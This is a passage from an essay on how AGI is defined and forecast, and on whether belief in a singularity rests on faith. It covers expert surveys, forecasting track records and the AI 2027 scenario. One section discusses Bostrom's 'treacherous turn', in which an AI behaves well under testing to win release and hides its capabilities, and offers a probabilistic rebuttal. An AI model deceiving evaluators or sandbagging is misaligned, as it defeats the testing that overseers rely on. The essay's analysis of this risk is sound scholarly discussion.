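Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disputed words if people recognize the dispute. Researchers also disagree about fairness, which has several incompatible mathematical definitions, but their disagreement is now widely recognized, so they can argue about it openly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to treat disagreements about AGI the same way, as signs of conflicting values. They credit Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, with doing so.

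The other five traps are:

- **Bad science.** When researchers don't define what they are testing, they can interpret almost any result as support.
- **Presumed neutrality.** A definition can look purely technical but depend on someone's values. Legg and Hutter's formula is one of the examples.
- **The goal lottery.** People adopt a goal because of luck or incentives. A company has obvious reasons to define AGI by economic value, for instance, whether or not that is good for science or society.
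- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight different meanings of "general" in machine learning.
- **Exclusion.** A few companies with enormous computing power set goals that affect everyone, with little input from the public or from other academic subjects.

Bad science and the illusion of consensus are serious problems for forecasters. The other traps mostly concern which goals are worth pursuing, and progress toward a bad goal can still be easy to forecast. A company could pursue AGI for the wrong reasons, without consulting anyone, and forecasters could still predict when it would succeed.

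Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also answer the suggestion that AGI just needs a better definition. They argue that its cultural associations would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it, and that a single goal for the whole field leaves too little room for other goals. These are reasons not to adopt AGI as a goal, but someone can define AGI in order to predict it without sharing that goal.

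### Would more evidence settle the argument?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people keep disputing even when they agree on the facts. Calling a country democratic is partly a way of praising it, and people will disagree about which countries deserve the praise depending on whether they care most about elections, independent courts or equality.

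Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that AGI fits much of this description. People admire intelligence, it has many parts, new cases can change how we use the word, and the rival sides know they are disputing it. Gallie also required the rivals to share an agreed example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Humans are the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are generally intelligent, so AGI may not meet this condition.

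If AGI is contested in this way, learning more about what AI can do won't necessarily end the argument. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning. There was too little evidence about AI replacing workers to apply the economic definitions. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so another reviewer might reach different verdicts.

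Whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that announcement may affect share prices, regulation and research funding. Aguilera Briones therefore wants public institutions to be able to challenge and revise the definitions they take from AI companies.

But people can make forecasts about contested concepts. Philosophers may never agree on what democracy is, but anyone can predict whether Freedom House, which rates countries by published criteria, will rate a country "free" next year. The dispute over AGI could also end in practice if a system met nearly every definition, because few people would still care where the border was.

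### Does "general" mean anything without a list of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the complaint that AGI is an unclear concept. It defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation, transfer between tasks and robustness. Whether an AI meets them depends on which tasks we consider, how often each one comes up, how we score performance, and what resources the AI may use, so we can call a system AGI only relative to a particular choice of all four. Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" if they don't specify these choices.

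Whether an AI passes a test can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of household tasks, and the pass mark is 80%. If office work makes up nine-tenths of the test, the AI scores 87.5% and passes. If the test is split evenly, it scores 57.5% and fails.

However, Majumdar's proofs show less than the conclusions suggest. To prove that the verdict can change with the mix of tasks, Majumdar compares a test consisting only of a task the AI does well with a test consisting only of a task it does badly. Neither is a test of general intelligence, and Majumdar's own breadth condition is supposed to exclude systems that are good in only one area.

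Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mixture of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that was already at the limit. Suppose the definition allows 10% failures and the AI fails 4% of the time. If testers replace 1% of the tasks with ones the AI always fails, its failure rate rises to about 5%, and it still passes. They would have to replace more than 6% of the tasks to disqualify it.

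Another of the theorems states that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is AGI. Majumdar infers that self-improving AI can't rely on certifying its own general intelligence. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which also implies that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever print "hello". Engineers can still test a particular program to find out what it usually does. Self-improvement needs only this weaker kind of evidence, because an AI could keep any change that made its successor score better on tests of AI research.

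Majumdar does allow claims about a limited range of task mixtures, which solves much of the problem. We can call a system general if it passes on every reasonable mixture, and not general if it passes on none. The choice of mixture matters only for systems that pass on some and fail on others.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and values

Calling AGI "unclear" can mean that it is vague, ambiguous or dependent on values, and each of these affects forecasts differently.

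A word is vague if it has no sharp border, as with "tall", where no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. Legg's Minimal AGI is vague because it covers whatever people can "typically" do. We can still test forecasts of when a vague concept will be met, but less precisely. If the best AI clearly falls short in 2029 and clearly qualifies in 2032, we can't say whether a forecast of 2030 was exactly right, but we can say that a forecast of 2050 was wrong.

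The term "AGI" is ambiguous because it can mean either a system that already has many skills or one that learns new skills efficiently. These might arrive many years apart, and defining one more precisely doesn't tell us when to expect the other, so forecasters have to say which they mean.

The term "AGI" depends on values, as "a good school" does, because people have to decide what is important before they can apply it. For example, they have to decide whether nursing, poetry and AI research should count equally, which they can't settle by measurement. The best a forecaster can do is state whose list of tasks they are using and who will judge the result.

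### How definitions affect the dates

Forecasts of AGI range from the next couple of years to the next century. The survey results in the table come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. The panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Digg reported Legg's estimate in November 2026, and Hassabis's comes from *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

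| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median), if it happens this century |
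| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same as for the expert panel | 2047 (median), if it happens this century |
| Shane Legg, 2026 | AI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

The largest gap is the 69 years between the two results from the 2023 survey. Definitions alone don't easily explain it, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that automating all labour also requires employers to adopt the machines doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because the survey asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future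 of AI*).

The gap probably has more to do with how people answer such questions. Someone who pictures a surgeon or a judge may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so a clearer definition of AGI wouldn't eliminate such differences.

The direction in which forecasts have moved is more reliable than the dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the one for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Both moved earlier but remained decades apart.

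The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more precise. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The professionals are those of 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better at their jobs. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

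The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the date of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). The experts' dates imply an overall chance of about 60% by 2065, so the chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about words?

Legg's forecast doesn't contradict the panel's, because an AI could do everything that people can typically do and still be worse than a very good tax lawyer. But according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he also expects "full AGI", a harder goal that includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after Minimal AGI. If Minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

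Full AGI sounds at least as difficult as the panel's test, but the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of passing that test by 2039. The conditions about cost, sale and agreement might delay the panel's date by a few years. Most of the remaining gap must be disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. The panel may be too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

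Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. Legg and Hassabis seem to agree that AGI is probably only a few years away, but they define it differently. Hassabis's standard is close to Legg's full AGI, and he expects AI to meet it by about 2029, whereas Legg expects full AGI in the early 2030s.

Asking several people about the same event is the cleanest way to find differences of belief. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026, two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). They work together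 and use the same definition, so the two-year difference presumably reflects different beliefs.

We can see the effect of the definition by asking the same people about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to reach 80% reliability on METR's eight-hour software tasks by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. Someone who regarded that level of reliability as AGI could therefore accept all their forecasts and still expect AGI by 2030.

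### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. People may disagree about where the Bay Area begins, but someone driving there from far away doesn't need to know until they get close. Similarly, when all AI was narrow, nobody needed an exact definition of AGI to understand roughly what it meant.

Toner agrees that the word used to be useful in this way, but thinks AI is now too close to AGI for that. The best systems already meet some people's definitions and still fall well short of others'. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But its abilities are uneven, so it meets different definitions years apart.

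How much this matters depends on how fast AI is progressing and what the forecast is for. If Legg is right, AI will take three to six years to get from Minimal AGI to full AGI. An uncertainty of that size would matter little to a government planning pensions fifty years ahead, but a lot to a company signing a five-year contract.

Vague words can still have clear cases. Some philosophers hold that a vague statement is definitely true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. A man who is 2.1 metres tall is definitely tall by this test. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a definition on which AGI exists when you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, and concludes that AI clearly hasn't reached it. "Almost any" is vague, but AI falls short wherever we could reasonably draw the line.

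A forecaster who didn't want to choose a definition could therefore give two dates, one for when AI meets the easiest reasonable definition and one for when it meets every reasonable definition. By Toner's account, the first date has passed.

### Milestones instead of a word

Toner would prefer people to name the specific event they think will change the world, such as AI research no longer needing people, AI becoming as adaptable as humans, or AI becoming able to maintain its own supply of energy and chips. Fully automated AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, whereas adaptable AI might cause permanent job losses. Someone worried about a singularity should therefore mainly forecast the automation of AI research, and doesn't need a date for AGI.

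The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is the event in the 2023 survey, the developments we most need to prepare for will already have happened. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* points out that specific milestones also make it easier to show that a forecaster was wrong.

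But a specific milestone can still be hard to check. No company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so someone would have to judge which the company would keep. The forum post also discusses a "point of no return", after which people concerned about AI risk can no longer do much to reduce it. Reaching that point matters more than most test results, but people might lose their influence too gradually for anyone to identify when it happened.

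Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that every kind of definition of AGI has a serious flaw. If we define AGI by its economic effects, we can't test for it in a laboratory, because the effects depend on how people use it. If we define it by what happens inside the system, we can't easily check whether a system qualifies. If we define it by test results, developers can build systems that pass the tests but aren't much use. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was unmistakable and had immediate effects, and conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

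We can still forecast things that we identify only in retrospect. Economists regularly forecast recessions, though they often can't confirm that one has begun until months later. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they argue that a date for AGI is of little practical use. A business couldn't use it to work out how soon AI will change its industry, because companies may take decades to adopt a new technology.

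### Who is moving the goalposts?

Sceptics accuse AI companies of weakening the definition of AGI to fit what they have already built. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that companies had "enormous incentives" to declare some new system to be AGI, and the following year OpenAI told reporters that they were in the AGI era. Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of inventing a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. The Turing test was the most famous standard for machine intelligence for decades, but few sceptics changed their minds when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it.

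Companies can also drop the term. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* (2026) describes several leaders distancing themselves from it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called the term "outdated", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI as his company's contract defined it. Gizmodo suspected that this was because language models couldn't reach AGI. But by September, OpenAI and Nvidia were both announcing AGI.

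Changing a test for AGI can be reasonable. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, until Deep Blue showed that it didn't. After that, it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging changes to a scientific theory by whether the revised theory predicts anything new or only explains away past failures. Similarly, a new test of AGI is fair if the people who propose it say in advance what result would change their minds.

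ARC Prize has twice replaced its puzzles with harder ones, and Chollet has said when this should stop. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him as saying that we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI. On this definition, looking for new tests is how we find out whether AGI has arrived, even if it might seem like moving the goalposts. The weakness is that the designers might fail to think of a new test when one is still possible.

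Forecasters can avoid most of these accusations by fixing the standard in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet. But other people can still use the same word differently. Toner suggested replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" in 2026, because AI was still far enough away from it for the word to be useful. Later that year, on 29 September, a US executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anyone who uses the word in a forecast should now explain that they don't mean it in the government's sense, which includes existing AI.

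## Is the forecast of AGI and a singularity an article of faith?

A clear forecast can still rest on faith. Critics complain that the forecast of AGI and a singularity lacks evidence, resembles a religion, and could never be refuted. Resembling a religion doesn't determine whether a belief is justified. Lack of evidence is a more serious problem, and so is being impossible to refute, because nothing that happens can be a reason for a belief that someone would keep whatever happened.

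### Argument, observation or faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who believe in a singularity are fideists, meaning that they hold the belief on faith, without support from argument or observation. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The claim that a singularity will happen within about a century is "weighty" and "unseen". It would be profoundly important, and nobody has observed it.
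2. There are only three positions on what could justify believing such a claim. Rationalists require a proof or a deductive argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists are willing to believe without evidence or even against it.
3. The abstract arguments for a singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived a singularity, and what we do perceive counts against it. A "sharp toddler", they write, makes a mockery of any machine that tries to communicate in ordinary language.
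5. Believers in a singularity are therefore fideists. Some religious thinkers, such as Kierkegaard, have defended fideism, but it has no place in science or engineering.

This conclusion concerns the believers' reasons and doesn't settle whether a singularity will happen. One could happen even if everyone who expected it had bad reasons, just as people who pick lottery numbers on faith occasionally win.

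The full version, written with Paul Bello and published in 2012, supports the third step by disputing Chalmers's premise that there will eventually be human-level AI. It suggests that human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. Mathematicians have described "infinite-time" machines, which could complete infinitely many steps and then carry on calculating. If our minds worked like that, no ordinary program could match them. Doubt about this premise weakens every conclusion that depends on it.

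The objection shows that Chalmers's premise isn't certain, but a forecast can rest on uncertain premises. There is no evidence that brains complete infinitely many steps, and the bare possibility that they do shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in the premise much.

The second step is also too restrictive if we read it strictly. A doctor who warns a heavy smoker about lung cancer can't prove that this patient will get it, and can't perceive a tumour that doesn't exist yet. The doctor relies on what happened to other smokers, and nobody would call that faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow for moderate and weak forms of rationalism and empiricism, so the dispute is about how much evidence is enough.

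Vinge replied that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. He recommended considering several scenarios and watching for signs of each. He admitted that some of the people building the technology might rely a little on faith over reason, but he didn't mind, because without some faith entrepreneurs would have fewer failures but also fewer innovations.

The fourth step holds up least well today. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did the actual humans, so language ability is no longer evidence against human-level AI. There is less evidence about an intelligence explosion, because people still direct each round of improvement. But METR found that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which nobody could have observed in 2012. Economists have also estimated whether AI research could sustain runaway growth. Their estimates are uncertain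 and partly conflict, so they don't justify much confidence, but a forecast that relies on them still has some evidence behind it.

### Kelly's five assumptions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes a similar complaint in *The AI Cargo Cult*, without the philosophical argument. He identifies five assumptions behind the idea that superhuman AI will soon take over, and finds no evidence for any of them.

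| Assumption | Kelly's objection | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate | Only the resources put into AI are growing exponentially | The length of software tasks that AI can do doubles every few months |
| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Human minds are specialised, and every design has trade-offs | One model can do many kinds of task, but very unevenly |
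| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Only something like brain tissue could think like a human at a similar speed | Mostly irrelevant, because AI could improve AI without thinking like a human |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | Other physical quantities are finite, and humans may already be at the maximum | AI has solved mathematical problems that people couldn't |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Thinking can't replace experiments | Still a serious objection |

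Kelly defined exponential growth as doubling at a regular interval, and wrote that there was "zero evidence" of it in AI however one measured intelligence. METR's time horizon now fits his definition quite well. He could reply that the length of software tasks isn't a measure of intelligence. But his claim covered every measure, and a singularity depends more on what AI can do than on whether we call it intelligent.

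Kelly's objection that intelligence has limits doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion if the limit is well above the human level. Aircraft transformed travel even though nothing can go faster than light. Kelly also asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the maximum. The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence that we aren't in mathematics, though they don't show how much higher the limit is.

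Kelly's best objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or months to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to discover anything new. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could rapidly improve AI, because many AI experiments run entirely on computers, although they need enough chips.

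Kelly concludes that if no evidence supports the five assumptions, the idea is closer to a religious belief. But many unsupported beliefs are not religious, such as an investor's confidence in a bad company. To show that belief in a singularity is religious, a critic has to examine what the believers hope for and where their ideas come from.

### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has done this in most detail. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his account of "Apocalyptic AI", a movement that he traces mainly to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Ray Kurzweil. It has four elements:

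- The world divides into mind and body, or software and hardware.
- People feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world of computation will overcome these limitations.
- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci finds the same structure in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation, in which God replaces a corrupt world with a perfect one and gives the faithful new bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he argues that pervasive religious ideas about the end of the world produced the beliefs about AI. Kurzweil has done little to discourage the comparison. When documentary makers asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet."

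In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) makes a similar comparison for AGI under the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" He writes that the excitement itself makes him suspicious, especially because people define AGI in so many ways.

Geraci's description fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but none of its four elements appears in the six-step argument for a singularity. Someone could expect AI to set off an intelligence explosion without believing that minds are separate from bodies or that anyone will ever upload a mind, and many who expect an explosion are afraid of it.

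A religious origin wouldn't make the forecast false either. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1927 that the universe is expanding, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his later idea that it had a beginning because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers had to settle the matter by observation, and his religion had no bearing on what they saw.

Religious claims can even be easy to test. Geraci and Robinson's symposium came out of a conference in the garden of the Panacea Society, a small English group that expected the return of Jesus. The society sent squares of linen to thousands of people around the world, promised that water infused with them would cure all ills, and asked the recipients to report back. A doctor could have tested that claim in a few months, while a secular forecast with no date might be impossible to test in a lifetime.

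The resemblance to religion does matter when we rely on someone's judgement instead of their arguments. A person who hopes that AI will defeat death has a motive to overrate the evidence. *The AI Messiah*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the religious form of AI risk, prompted a discussion of the related worry that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. One commenter accepts that it is often sensible to distrust a convincing argument, because we have all heard convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong. But someone who did this every time could never learn anything surprising from an argument. The failures of past prophets are a reason to start with a low probability, but we should still examine the evidence that those prophets didn't have.

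### Likely or inevitable?

Will Douglas Heaven's 2025 essay in MIT Technology Review compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory rather than a religion. The comparison is loose, since a conspiracy theory usually involves a secret plot, while AI companies advertise their plans. Heaven's more important point is that the belief can survive failed predictions because believers can always move the date.

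Fisher and Severini (2025) give a more detailed history in *Making AI Inevitable*, where they distinguish two groups of "transformationalists". The weak ones think AI will probably transform society, and the strong ones think it is bound to. Vinge belonged to the strong group. In 1983 he wrote that nobody could yet predict which technical processes would lead to a singularity, and that this was "not important" because the singularity was coming anyway. Kurzweil traces accelerating progress back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny". Nick Bostrom, by contrast, has said that such a transformation depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, neither of which we can guarantee.

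According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who believes that AGI is on the horizon must defend three claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will continue to work much as it has, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. They conclude that the strongest version of this belief, which requires certainty about all three, relies more on "a sort of faith in technology" than on science.

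They are right about the strongest version. If each of the three claims is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is far from certain. But a forecast of 51% would still be very important, and it wouldn't require faith. AI could also reach the human level without the third claim being true, through steady progress that never became exponential.

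Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about how faith can influence evidence that seems neutral. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys of experts, including one he ran with Vincent Müller. But many of those experts may have believed in AGI because of Vinge and Kurzweil. Only 31% of the people invited to take the survey with Müller replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Someone who thinks AGI is nonsense is unlikely to attend a conference about it or answer a survey about when it will arrive.

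Belief in AGI, unlike belief in an eclipse, could also help to make it happen, because people who believe in AGI can pay for data centres. As Vinge himself pointed out, companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

### Could anything count against the forecast?

Some arguments about AI are difficult to refute because they explain in advance why the evidence against them will be misleading. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher finds an example in Bostrom's case that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Danaher says he doesn't want to ridicule people who worry about AI, and he accepts many of their claims, but he objects to this way of discounting evidence.

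In the philosophy of religion, the problem of evil is the objection that a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. A standard example is a deer that dies slowly in a forest fire, with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that we can't conclude that suffering is pointless because it seems so to us, since it may serve some greater good that only God understands.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about AI. People who are less worried suggest testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that an AI with harmful goals might behave well during the tests so that people would release it, and change its behaviour later, which he calls the "treacherous turn". It might even pretend to be less capable than it is. Danaher argues that in both cases the believer appeals to a mind far greater than ours to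 stop us from concluding that things are as they seem.

He then offers two opposite conclusions. One is that the idea is absurd, because we would have to suspect every AI, including Google's self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, of hiding its intelligence. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case we should worry more than he does and perhaps stop AI research altogether.

A position between these two is reasonable, because tests are useless only against a perfect deceiver. Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to be safe or deceptive. A safe AI always passes, but a deceptive one gives itself away in 20% of tests. If the AI passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 50% to about 10%. If deceptive AIs never gave themselves away, the chance would stay at 50%, so passing would be evidence of neither safety nor danger.

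Danaher's argument is about the danger of superintelligence, not whether AGI or a singularity will happen. But someone could defend a forecast of either in a similar way, by claiming that disappointing AI systems are only pretending to be weak, or that the breakthrough has happened in secret. A believer who always made such excuses could fairly be compared to a sceptical theist.

The better forecasters make their predictions easier to refute. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they included many dates and numbers, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. An independent project, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, has a page for each prediction, with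 the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict.

Forecasters can also state their assumptions as a model, as economists have done with the growth equation for an intelligence explosion. If AI took over more of the research but progress kept slowing, that would count against an explosion. We can't measure this precisely yet, but that doesn't make the theory an article of faith.

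A forecaster who moves the date may be responding to evidence rather than evading a failure. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. People who follow the evidence should sometimes find that it points to an earlier date than they expected, and sometimes to a later one. Someone who only ever postpones the singularity, and never becomes less confident that it will happen, is probably not learning from the failed forecasts.

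### The record on both sides

Many people have predicted AGI or something like it too early. Fisher and Severini's oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* cites Vinge's 1993 prediction that "within thirty years" we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023, although his range for the singularity itself runs until 2030. In 2007, Ben Goertzel thought a coordinated effort could bring a singularity by about 2016, but nobody made that effort, so it is hard to say whether he was wrong.

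Recent predictions by famous people have also done badly. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one success among five settled forecasts. The success was a forecast of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the failures came from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which may be worse than average. Even if these five were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

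Forecasts of specific, measurable progress have more often been too cautious than too optimistic. Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it typically took between six and 18 months. Nearly everyone else, including Todd, expected progress to be slower than it was.

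| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | It didn't |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence exist by 2023 | They didn't |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | It didn't |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI, in September 2026 |
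| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | It scored 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |

The researchers' median forecast for mathematics was about 28 years too late, which is especially striking because over a thousand of them took part and all had published at leading AI conferences. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

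Sceptics who rely on curves have made mistakes too. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth which looks exponential is usually the first half of an S-curve and will level off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that internet use in the United States has reached about 92%. Modis was right that the growth would slow, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet. But an S-curve is little help in forecasting unless we know its upper limit, and nobody knows the limit for AI.

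Broad predictions that machines would surpass people have tended to come true late or not at all, while many narrower achievements have come earlier than predicted. Forecasters may have underestimated how fast AI would master well-defined tasks and overestimated how much else would follow.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is a good test because it makes both kinds of prediction. It centers on a fictional company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever American company is in the lead. The results in the table come from the forecasters' own grading in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Todd's article, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026).

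| Subject | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annual revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
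| Stock market in 2026 | Up 30% | Up by less |
| Protest against AI in Washington | 10,000 people | None of that size |

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters thought it would happen somewhat later, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

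Progress has since come closer to the scenario. Todd puts it at 70–90% of the predicted pace, and Newsroom America reports that Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, had recently estimated about 70%. Haus's figure is similar to the forecasters' own, which makes theirs more credible, since people tend to judge their own predictions generously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, thinks the faster progress that METR estimates at Anthropic is about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

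The speed-up of AI research is the most important prediction in the scenario and the hardest to check. In a randomised trial METR ran with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. When METR tried a later study, it couldn't find enough programmers willing to work without AI. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate for Anthropic either.

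*AI 2027* also did not predict that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the following eight years a 10% chance, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably come later. If 2027 passes without AGI, the scenario will have been wrong about the date, but this will be only modest evidence against the wider view behind it.

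### Better AI, or a singularity?

A forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about the singularity. Two people might both expect AI to master programming and mathematics by 2026, but one expects an intelligence explosion to follow and the other expects decades of gradual change. If AI does master them by then, both forecasts will have been equally accurate, and we still won't know who is right about what follows.

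An example with invented numbers shows what we can learn from benchmarks. Suppose someone in 2024 considered three possibilities and then saw the rapid progress of the next two years.

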